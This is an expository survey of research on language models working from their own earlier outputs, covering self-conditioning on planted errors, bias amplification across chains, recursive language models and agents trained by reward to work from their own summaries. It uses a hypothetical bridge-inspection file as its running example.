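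The scoring leaves out inherited error. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 40, the model has written 43, and the next word is worth 12, an answer of 55 counts as correct.

The fall in accuracy could still come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. The experiment separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varying the share that were wrong. If every earlier answer is right, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, because the length hasn't changed.

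Both the length of the history and the errors in it affected accuracy. With an error-free history, larger models did better at turn 100, and models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But even these models became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in the history.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals another wrong total is fairly likely. The model may in effect infer that the author is bad at sums, much as it might infer that the author is a machine. This is a problem for a human-imitating predictor, which learns only to continue text as a person would.

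### Attempts to remove the effect

Qwen3 also has a reasoning mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The training may have taught the models to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. But their working also did not refer to the earlier totals, so they must have gone back to the words and numbers still in the input. A parent call can do the same only if the program lets it look up the source. Asking for step-by-step working was not enough by itself, since Gemma 3 models that worked this way still self-conditioned.

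The researchers tried three other remedies:

- **Self-verification.** They told the model to check its previous total before continuing. This helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the extra working soon filled its context. Qwen3 in reasoning mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
- **A sliding window.** They kept only the most recent turns in the input. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters did better the shorter the window was.
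- **Majority voting.** They ran the same Gemma model several times per turn and took the most common answer. This helped only slightly, perhaps because every run read the same misleading history.

The window works well here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But in the bridge file, a window that drops old mistakes could also drop the mention of the crack on page 412.

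Deleting a mistake from an agent's history doesn't undo its consequences. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments on self-conditioning have used planted histories with no environment, so they can't separate the record of an error from its effects on the world. If an agent has wrongly cancelled a repair at pier 6, deleting the record of the cancellation from its history leaves the repair cancelled and the agent unaware of it.

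Leaving the mistake in and labelling it may not stop a model from repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models acting as agents tend to repeat a command that has just failed, even when the feedback is accurate. A parent call might likewise copy a sentence from a half-page that the program has marked as false.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They caution that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such tasks were mistakes. An agent might also repeat an action because it can't generate a better one.

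### A counter that holds until something interrupts it

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored several parts of a long task separately. The model processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record it had to write a counter, copy a code and a random token, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's earlier answers stayed in its input. Most of the tests used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 without its reasoning mode.

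Over 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong, and a repeat on another machine gave the same result. Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers, which Serval calls local processing, stayed rare. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, partly because later records could repeat codes from much further back. The model also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

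Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record:

| Measure | Records only | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a counter error | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Local processing errors per step | 0.77% | 0.58% |

The counter failed in every run, but local processing was not measurably worse. The irrelevant text contained no wrong counts, so unfamiliar or distracting input can seriously harm performance even when it contains no false statements about the task.

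In another test, Serval added 10 to one of the model's own counters at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and the count was still 10 too high up to 20 steps later. When each message included a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, those later counters would be correct, because the model kept adding one to its previous answer. The planted error therefore caused inherited error but no visible self-conditioning. In both studies, what the model wrote next depended heavily on what it had written before, but the studies differ in how well the model updated the number. Serval attributes this difference to the running sum needing a lookup and often a two-digit addition at every turn, whereas the counter needs only one more than the last value, which a model can supply by continuing a pattern.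 Serval also planted only one error, after which the sequence was consistent again, while Sinha and colleagues could make a large share of the history wrong.

Reminders also protected the counter from the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when neutral text of the same length as the reminder was added, and in none when a correct reminder came before each message. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 14 runs with enough steps left to judge, four recovered for good, four recovered and relapsed, one recovered only briefly, and five never recovered.

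Serval's program always had access to the right count, but a program that reads a bridge file usually won't have access to the right answer. The bridge-file program can still track simple facts, such as how many half-pages a call has received and which pages they cover, and repeat them in every input. The study covers one simple task and one family of models, so it doesn't show how often other kinds of information would need repeating.

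### From a running history to a parent call

Both experiments probably overstate the danger to a parent call in the bridge program. By turn 100, a model adding up numbers has 99 examples of itself doing the same task. A middle call has to merge its half-pages, which is a different task from writing one. The half-pages also arrive together in a fresh context, so a mistake in merging them can't affect the next group.

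The results carry over better to systems in which a call reads earlier outputs of its own kind. In OpenAI's book system, for example, if several summaries in the previous context had left out who was speaking, the next summary might well have done so too. Running summaries are an even closer match, because the model repeatedly revises its own text. Self-conditioning might be one reason running summaries had more faults than trees when Chang and colleagues tested both with small pieces, though they did not test for it.

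An experimenter could easily run a similar test on parent calls by planting errors in nine of the ten half-pages, leaving the tenth alone, and asking only about the tenth. Any loss of accuracy would come from reading flawed text, not from inheriting a false statement. To check that the errors cause the loss, and not just the editing, the experimenter should also run the test with nine half-pages that have been edited but are correct.

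Planted errors, however, are a doubtful substitute for natural ones. A random wrong number may look stranger than a mistake the model would make itself, which could make it easier to notice or make the whole text seem less reliable. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to recognise and correct them. The training did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, even when the artificial errors covered the natural ones well. When a model did catch its own mistake, it often made the same mistake again.

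Developers could save money on decomposition transcripts by adding artificial errors to good half-pages and recording how engineers respond. The predictor might then learn to handle artificial errors without getting much better at handling errors from its own leaf calls. Transcripts with real sub-answers from the current model cost more but are more likely to help.

### How a weak preference can grow

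So far the model has read its own text within one conversation. In a tall tree, each level instead reads what the level below wrote and passes on a new version. Cognitive scientists study similar chains of people, in which each person learns from examples the previous person produced, and call the process *iterated learning*. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory of iterated learning to language models.

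Each learner starts with the same prior probabilities $P_0(h)$ for the possible rules $h$ behind the examples. After seeing examples $d$, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P_0(h).$$

It then picks the most probable rule and uses it to write examples for the next learner.

Suppose a writer with a cautious style reports minor wear on a bridge as "monitor" 70% of the time and "sound" 30%, and a writer with a plain style does the reverse. Each learner starts out favoring the cautious style, 55% to 45%. It reads two verdicts from the previous writer, chooses the more probable style, and writes two verdicts in that style.

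Two verdicts of "sound" favour the plain style strongly enough to outweigh the preference, so the learner chooses it. One verdict of each kind is equally likely under both styles, so the slight preference decides and the learner chooses the cautious style. Two verdicts of "monitor" lead to the same choice. A plain writer produces two "sound" verdicts only 49% of the time ($0.7^2$), so the next learner switches to the cautious style with a probability of 51%. A cautious writer produces them 9% of the time, so the next learner stays cautious with a probability of 91%. If $p_t$ is the chance that writer $t$ is cautious, then

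$$p_{t+1} = 0.51\,(1-p_t) + 0.91\,p_t.$$

If the first writer is plain, the chance of a cautious writer grows as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cautious style | 0% | 51% | 71% | 80% | 83% | 85% |

A 55% preference has become an 85% majority, although no learner changed its preferences and the first writer had the opposite style. The preference grew because each learner always picked the most probable style. If each learner instead sampled a style from its updated probabilities, the long-run figure would be 55%.

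Under the assumptions of Ren and colleagues' theorem, the chain settles completely on a rule at a peak of the prior. But the example stops at 85% because two verdicts are a small sample and sometimes mislead the next learner.

More evidence per round slows the drift. With ten verdicts instead of two, the chance of a cautious writer is 15% after one round and 27% after two. The bridge program is close to this case, so a slight preference could grow only a little there. It could grow more in a deeper tree, or in one that merges two answers at a time.

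Ren and colleagues tested the theory on models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. In one task, a model worked out from examples which of five objects switched on a light, then used its rule to write examples for the next round. The researchers called one object "screen" and added an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The evidence about the screen was inconclusive, yet over several rounds the models tended to conclude that it did not switch on the light. When the evidence was weak, this belief approached certainty under five of six versions of the prompt.

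The rules also stopped fitting some of the original examples. For one version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average rose to 7.0 when the model checked its rule against those examples in every round, and to 7.7 when an outside program checked it instead.

In another task the models invented acronyms, and each round used the previous round's acronyms as examples. In one set of runs, four of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, and by the end about 94% of the acronyms were. When the researchers passed only uncommon ones to the next round, the share was 25%. A filter can therefore limit a bias, but only if someone already knows about the bias.

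### What a hundred retellings leave out

In a transmission chain, each output becomes the next input, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that small biases in a single output can grow along the chain until properties of the text, such as toxicity and length, settle near a typical level. This pull was stronger for toxicity than for length.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. One chain began with an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in the story, and an average of 8.8 survived to the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 calls, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

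The city's name always survived, but the dates survived only about a third of the time. Half of the expressions of doubt, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one round, though the story contained only two, so this rate may not hold for other texts. In a separate test with ten texts on artificial sweeteners, the model made cautious texts more confident and very confident texts less so. Their scores on a ten-point scale of certainty began between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4.

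Competition between points also affected how much of them survived. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed on arguments about new housing, the environmental argument, which they had classed as weak, kept 34% of its key ideas alone and 14% alongside three others. Similarly, a small sign of damage in a bridge report might survive in a short note but disappear when a model call merges it with more dramatic findings.

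Translation chains change facts as well as dropping them. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One story, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver fined because his load fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After two rounds, the story was nearly intact. By round 10, it was about a bus that received a $50,000 fine. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation and the story included an explosion.

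Texts lost facts much more slowly when repeatedly translated through French than through Thai. When the chains mixed several languages and models, only 5% to 8% of the facts matched the original by round 10. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better. Instructions that forbade changing any details also helped, and so did making the model always choose its most likely next word. With that setting, texts translated through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

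Choosing the most likely output preserved facts here, but in Ren and colleagues' light task it made the models settle on a rule faster. A translation's input largely determines the right output, so randomness mostly adds mistakes. When the input leaves several answers open, choosing the most likely one makes the answer depend more on the model's preferences.

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's news chains, the losses were largest at the start, while the text was still close to the original, and later versions changed little. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in work on repeated rewriting of computer code, with large changes first and then stability. If input shift made machine-written text hard for a model to read, losses should instead grow as the text moves further from human writing. The pattern suggests that models can relay their own text reliably, although the details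 left by round 20 may be the easiest ones to keep.

The losses aren't evidence that the model imitated people badly either, because the instruction was to include only the important parts, and people also shorten stories and drop expressions of doubt when they retell them. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not run human chains with the same instruction, so their study doesn't establish how much of the loss a careful person would have avoided.

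For the bridge program, the first two rounds matter far more than the hundredth. Most facts should survive two levels if the calls have enough space, but expressions of doubt may be lost. For example, a leaf call might write that someone "probably" replaced a bearing, and the middle call might report the replacement without the "probably". As a precaution, each leaf call could put its confidence in a separate field, which the program copies unchanged to the final call.

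## Recursive language models: prompting against training on transcripts

A parent call can learn to merge its copies' answers from a few worked examples in its prompt, which takes far less work than collecting decomposition transcripts and training on them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that most systems in which a model calls itself use an existing model that was never trained to combine its copies' outputs. Recursive language models are a useful case because one group of researchers tried both prompting and training.

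### Decomposition from worked examples

EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 ten worked examples of arithmetic with nested brackets. In one, 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)) becomes 2 × (4 − 1 × −2), then 2 × (4 − −2), then 2 × 6, then 12. GPT-3 had to simplify new expressions the same way, so after the first step it was working from its own text.

| Levels of nesting | Correct, in steps | Correct, answering directly | Mistakes | Malformed outputs |
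|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 33.8% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 46.3% |

Working in steps helped at every depth, but mistakes became much more common as the nesting increased. EleutherAI defines the mistakes column as the share of steps that were wrong, but the figures are so close to the share of wrong final answers that they may be shares of problems instead.

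If each extra level were as reliable as the first, GPT-3 would have solved about 44% of the two-level problems and 29% of the three-level ones. The real figures are lower. Deeper problems start with longer expressions, which have more brackets to copy correctly, and this is a more likely cause than unfamiliar input. Once GPT-3 has correctly simplified the innermost level of a three-level problem, what remains looks like any other two-level problem. EleutherAI suggests that the steps had become too complex, or that the examples didn't specify the task well enough.

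In a second test, GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions, using separate calls with one prompt for listing the values it needed and another for combining them. Accuracy was 22.0% at one level, 5.7% at two and 0.9% at three, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers.

Three of the published examples for the combining prompt replace a wrong sub-answer with the correct value without showing where it came from. One of them starts from the sub-answer f(5) = 5 but uses 44 in its working. If the experiment used these examples, they taught GPT-3 that a parent call may ignore its sub-answers and supply its own values. With so few examples, a mistake like this can change the task the model infers from the prompt.

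Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a more careful prompt at Anthropic. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and examples built on 14 questions. In their *factored decomposition*, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate context, and then reads the sub-answers to choose a final answer. They compared this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) and with writing the sub-questions and sub-answers in one context.

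| Method | Accuracy | Final answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The last two columns measure *faithfulness*, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Factored decomposition did best on both. The calls that answered sub-questions usually didn't include the user's wrong suggestion, and the final call's answer depended more on the sub-answers. That dependence makes the reasoning easier to audit, but it also makes the final call more likely to repeat an error in them.

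Accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. The model's reading of its own sub-answers probably wasn't the main cause, because it also read them in the one-context version and lost only 0.4 points. The rest of the loss more likely came from *context isolation*, meaning that a call answering a sub-question receives only that sub-question and none of the other work. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, got no useful answer, and repeated the sub-question, even though the researchers had added examples to prevent this.

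They had also regenerated or edited the reasoning in their examples until it was valid. Such examples show a model how to use good sub-answers but not how to respond to bad ones.

### How a recursive language model works

In both experiments, the researchers fixed the way the model would split a task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide by writing code:

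1. A program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session.
2. The *root call* receives a short description of the text, such as its length and opening words, but not the text itself.
3. The root call writes code that can search the text, cut it into slices and call a model on each slice, often in a loop.
4. The program runs the code and keeps the sub-answers in variables.
5. The program adds the code to the root call's history, along with a short extract of anything the code printed.
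6. The root call writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer or names a variable that contains one.

For the bridge file, the root call could write a loop that requests a list of defects, in a fixed format, for each ten-page section. Ordinary code could then sort the results by pier. No model would have to read 100 half-pages, so their wording would do no harm as long as they kept to the format. But errors would pass through the code just as they pass through a parent call, so the code couldn't recover the missing record of the crack on page 412.

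Whether two engineers are describing the same crack can't be settled with code. For tasks like this, the root call can join the sub-answers and send them to another call. Zhang and colleagues recommend this in their prompt, and one of the prompt's examples also passes a running record from one section of a book to the next. In both cases, a call reads the model's own earlier output.

Zhang and colleagues set a limit on *recursion depth*. At depth 0, the root call can run code but can't call a model. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls. At depth 2 or 3, some of its sub-calls can have their own Python session and make further calls. Recursion depth differs from height because, even at depth 1, the root call can collect leaf answers, send them to a second call and read that call's reply. The model can also use fewer levels than the limit allows.

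### Results from depth 0 to depth 3

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model gets a long list of questions and must determine, for example, whether more of them concern places or people. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must list every pair of users whose questions meet some condition.

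| Root model | Benchmark | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp+ | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp+ | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
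| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

When GPT-5 was the root, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls, so at depth 1 GPT-5 read another model's text. At depth 2 and beyond, a GPT-5-mini call could also read answers from other GPT-5-mini calls.

GPT-5's scores on OOLONG-Pairs rose at every step as the limit increased, from 43.9 to 76.0, so any harm from reading such answers was smaller than the benefit of dividing the work further. But this is weak evidence of how well a model reads prose written by its copies, because code can do most of the merging in this task. Once the sub-calls have labelled each question, a short program can list the pairs. The benchmark also has only 20 queries.

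The rise and fall on CodeQA is probably noise. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the drop from 66 to 58 is only four tasks. Extra levels may also help less when the answer depends on a few files.

Qwen3-Coder gained much less from recursion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which were common in its code and also became a problem in the sub-calls once those could write code. A call with a syntax error may return nothing usable, which is a different problem from unfamiliar input or a false sub-answer. But syntax errors don't explain why the BrowseComp+ score rose by 23 points at depth 2.

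Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) reran three of the benchmarks at depths 0 and 1 in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. With GPT-5, allowing sub-calls lowered CodeQA from 65.2 to 59.5 and BrowseComp+ from 89.7 to 86.0, and raised OOLONG from 50.5 to 53.0. With Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls raised CodeQA by six points, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen a ten-point loss. We can't learn much about how models read sub-answers from effects that change sign between runs.

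Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the method's success. They got a larger gain by running the root call eight times, keeping the runs that gave the most common answer, and choosing among these by stated confidence and length. This raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG from 53.0 to 65.5.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried depths 1 and 2 with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Depth 2 never did better than depth 1. On OOLONG, for example, DeepSeek scored 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2. With 20 questions and one run per setting, that gap is less than two questions. DeepSeek had scored zero without the recursive program, but only because it wrote the answers it found in the wrong format.

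Wang's examples of failures are more informative than the averages. In one, DeepSeek had to find "special magic numbers" hidden in a long text. At depth 2 it instead returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which are the numbers of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus especially stable. Wang attributes this departure from the text to the deeper recursion. It could happen if a sub-call received the question without the passage and answered from general knowledge. If the parent call had not received the text either, the answer would seem plausible given its input.

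Theory gives little reason to expect much from one or two extra levels of recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that a single context with summarisation can, in principle, solve any problem that recursion to a fixed depth can.

However, the theorem in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) concerns what is possible with perfect execution, so the divided task may still be easier for a real model.

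### How far a better prompt can go

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Without a warning about cost, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. On OOLONG, adding examples of other recursive runs improved both GPT-5's first attempt at splitting the task and its final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried detailed instructions on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% as a recursive language model, and 65.6% when the prompt also explained how to decompose the problems. Similar advice lowered the score to 28.6% when the model had no Python session, so the advice helped only when the model had one.

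The instructions required the root call to check each sub-answer before using it, for instance by rephrasing the question and asking it again. The root call then had to copy the checked value into the next sub-question, with any other information needed to answer that question. Each sub-call therefore received something like an ordinary textbook problem, even though a model had supplied some of the numbers. This should reduce both inherited error and input shift, but the experiment changed them together, so it can't show which mattered more.

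### Training RLM-Qwen3-8B on transcripts

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the root role. The transcripts came from Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, 60 times as many. It acted as the root on 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a separate collection of long-text tasks, while the untrained Qwen3-8B answered the sub-calls. This produced 2,250 transcripts, which the researchers prepared in four steps:

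- They removed transcripts that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. The paper rounds this to 1,000.
- They made each root turn a separate training example. The input was the full history up to that point, and the target was what the root call wrote next.
- They removed turns whose history was too long for Qwen3-8B, using a limit of about 100,000 characters.
- They ran a program to correct common formatting mistakes. In 16% of turns, Qwen3-Coder had misused the command for writing a final answer, and in 13% it had misused the one for returning a stored variable.

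The model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, thus learned to produce only the root call's outputs. Answers from sub-calls were part of its input, usually only when the code had printed them, and the history then contained a short extract.

Training took the equivalent of 48 hours on one H100 chip. Across the four benchmarks, the trained model beat the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same role by a median of 28.3%. This is probably a relative increase (from 20 points to about 26, for example), because Zhang and colleagues calculate their other improvements that way. The trained model was also more than three times as fast.

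### Better code or better reading

The gain could have come from writing better code, splitting tasks more sensibly, or making better use of sub-answers. Most of the evidence points to the first two.

Correcting the formatting mistakes in the transcripts made the trained model much better, although the corrections didn't change how the root call interpreted any sub-answer. Zhang and colleagues had also found that small models such as Qwen3-8B struggled in the root role because they were weak at coding. They attribute the trained model's increase in speed to better decisions and fewer mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls in runs that failed, which suggests that it often split tasks badly. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a later paper on similar systems, reports that five of six models used fewer sub-call tokens on average after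 training.

The researchers designed the training around the root call's coding and delegation. They assumed that a sub-call is much like any other request to a language model, so the model needs little special training to handle it. This is reasonable for a leaf call that reads ten pages of an inspector's report. It is less convincing for a call that reads ten half-pages written by other calls, yet the training data included no outputs from such calls as targets.

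The result is therefore good evidence that about a thousand transcripts can teach a small model to run the program, but weak evidence that they teach it to read its copies' answers. A direct test would be to give the trained and untrained models the same stored sub-answers and ask each only for the final answer. Another would be to train a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the transcripts with the printed sub-answers blanked out. If that copy improved just as much, training on the sub-answers would have contributed nothing to the gain.

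The method can also limit input shift by keeping most of the text out of the root call's input. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce particular passages in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The training also improved its performance on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with four times as many passages to track. The root call receives a short description in both cases, so a text can be 16 times as long without changing that input much.

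### A stronger model in the engineer's place

These transcripts have the same structure as those in the first process of iterated amplification, but with Qwen3-Coder in place of the person. They therefore give the small model a definite target, but that target is what Qwen3-Coder wrote, which may differ from what a person would have written. After reading that bearing B2 is "replaced, replaced, see above", an engineer might open the file, while Qwen3-Coder might use the sentence as it is or request a new summary. Qwen3-Coder's choice could be better or worse than the engineer's, but a predictor trained on it would learn to imitate Qwen3-Coder rather than the engineer.

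Qwen3-Coder also has habits that would be bad to copy. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it had a list of 787 questions and had to find every pair of users who had each asked a question of certain kinds. Its sub-calls labelled the questions in batches, and its code found 131 qualifying users and stored all the pairs. If the labels were right, it already had the correct answer. But the root call kept checking that answer, repeated much of the work with new sub-calls, and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer.

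This failure came from how the parent call handled its sub-answers, since there is no sign of an error in the sub-answers. Zhang and colleagues think the likely causes were that the model wasn't trained for the role and that the prompt wasn't tuned to the model. Better training might well fix the problem, but training on a transcript like this one would teach the model to repeat the mistake. Removing runs that scored zero excludes the worst cases but keeps runs with partly correct answers.

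Removing runs that scored zero could cause the overconfidence that Douglas and colleagues' analysis predicts for selected data, because a run is more likely to score zero if the root call trusted a false sub-answer. The filter would do no harm if the remaining runs included enough cases in which the root call caught a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many there were.

The histories also had the mismatch that DAgger addresses, because every earlier turn in training came from Qwen3-Coder, while in use the small model reads its own earlier code. The sub-answers matched more closely because Qwen3-8B wrote them, but their style may also have changed if the trained model answers its own sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues expect that getting the most from the method will require many more examples, ideally on-policy ones.

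### Training the calls at every level

Gandhi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train one model at every level of the call tree, including on the sub-tasks it creates. Each call earns a reward for completing its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus based on the share of its immediate sub-calls that succeed. The bonus uses the share rather than the number of successes because rewarding each success would encourage the model to make pointless calls.

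This training is on-policy. The current model writes both the sub-questions and the sub-answers, and it learns from the results when its copies use them. New kinds of sub-question enter the training data automatically, so designers don't have to predict them as Christiano and colleagues did.

Sub-calls usually outnumber root calls, so Gandhi and colleagues give each level of the tree equal total weight to keep the many small tasks near the bottom from dominating training. In a crafting game, where making one item may require making several others first, they allowed six levels of delegation in training and twelve in testing. They report that the model solved much harder tasks than those it had trained on, delegating up to ten levels deep. Wang's poor results at depth 2 may therefore reflect a lack of training more than a limit of recursion.

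This is encouraging for parent calls, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on how they read, because the model was learning to split tasks, solve them and combine the results together. Crafting tasks also have outcomes that a program can check exactly. Gandhi and colleagues had no such check on the sub-answers for long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, so they used GPT-5-mini as a judge. If the judge misses an invented detail, training rewards the sub-call for writing it. Like the reward-trained book model, this model isn't learning to imitate people.

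*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) treats splitting a task, solving the parts and judging the results as three separate abilities, and gives evidence that each needs its own training signal. Training only the root call, as Zhang and colleagues did, may therefore not be enough for a predictor whose parent calls have to recognise a bad half-page.

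## Agents trained by reward to work from their own summaries

An agent that searches the web or repairs software keeps a record of its actions and their results, and on a long task this record eventually fills its context. The usual remedy is *compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the common form, in which the program prompts the model to summarise its progress and then starts a fresh context with that summary. Every later call is a parent call, because the model is working from text it wrote. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train agents to work from their own summaries, and some tested the same agent with and without the training.

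### A chain of summaries

Suppose an agent reads the bridge file in order, ten pages at a time, and rewrites a half-page of notes after each ten, like the running summaries that Chang and colleagues tested. The calls form a chain rather than a tree, and the last call has height 99 instead of 2. A crack recorded on page 5 reaches the final answer only if all 100 calls keep it, while a crack recorded on page 995 depends only on the last call. If each call keeps a crack 99% of the time, the one on page 5 reaches the final answer about 37% of the time, compared with 97% in the tree.

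A chain also has the advantage that each call has some information about the earlier pages. A call that keeps a running total could detect that a bearing has moved three centimetres in thirty years, which nothing would have prompted the tree's leaf calls to report.

Real agents compact much less often than this. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) allows at most three compactions per task, so an early detail passes through four calls and would survive 96% of the time at the same rate.

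Compaction suits tasks in which early details stop mattering. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of recursive language models, GPT-5 scored 70.5 on BrowseComp+ when it worked from summaries and 91.3 when it could go back to the stored documents and make sub-calls. Part of that gap may be because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes context folding, in which the model can open a branch for a sub-task, work there, and return a short message. The program then deletes the branch's intermediate steps and keeps only the message. A branch can't open further branches. Each branch begins with a copy of the main thread, including the messages from earlier branches, so its context isn't isolated.

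### How the final reward reaches a summary

To train such an agent, developers cut each run wherever the model's context was rewritten. In *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a run with $K$ summaries becomes $K+1$ training examples. If $q$ is the question and $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th summary, the examples start from

$$q,\quad (q,s^{(1)}),\quad \ldots,\quad (q,s^{(K)}),$$

and each one continues until the next summary or the final answer. Only the final answer earns a score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent attempts each question several times, and the training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Every part of an attempt gets the same credit.

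*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this rule, in which the credit is the score minus the average. Suppose an agent attempts a question about the bridge eight times and succeeds three times. The average is 0.375, so everything it wrote in the successful attempts gets a credit of 0.625, and everything in the failed ones gets −0.375. If the question depends on the crack on page 412, summaries that omit the crack will mostly appear in failed attempts, and training will discourage them. But a summary that misdescribes pier 2 gets full credit if the question is about pier 6 and the agent answers correctly.

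In ReSum, a separate model writes the summaries, and the reinforcement learning doesn't train it. The agent learns only to read summaries and to collect material that leads to good ones. In MemAgent and CompactionRL, the agent writes its own summaries, and the reward also trains how it writes them.

Li and colleagues' method uses a second network to estimate how well a run is going, and gives less credit to text written long before the end. Cutting the run interferes with this. Each part is a separate example with the final reward at its end, so an early summary looks as if success followed immediately. They therefore scale down the credit for earlier parts:

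$$\hat A = (\gamma\lambda)^{N} A^{\text{loc}}.$$

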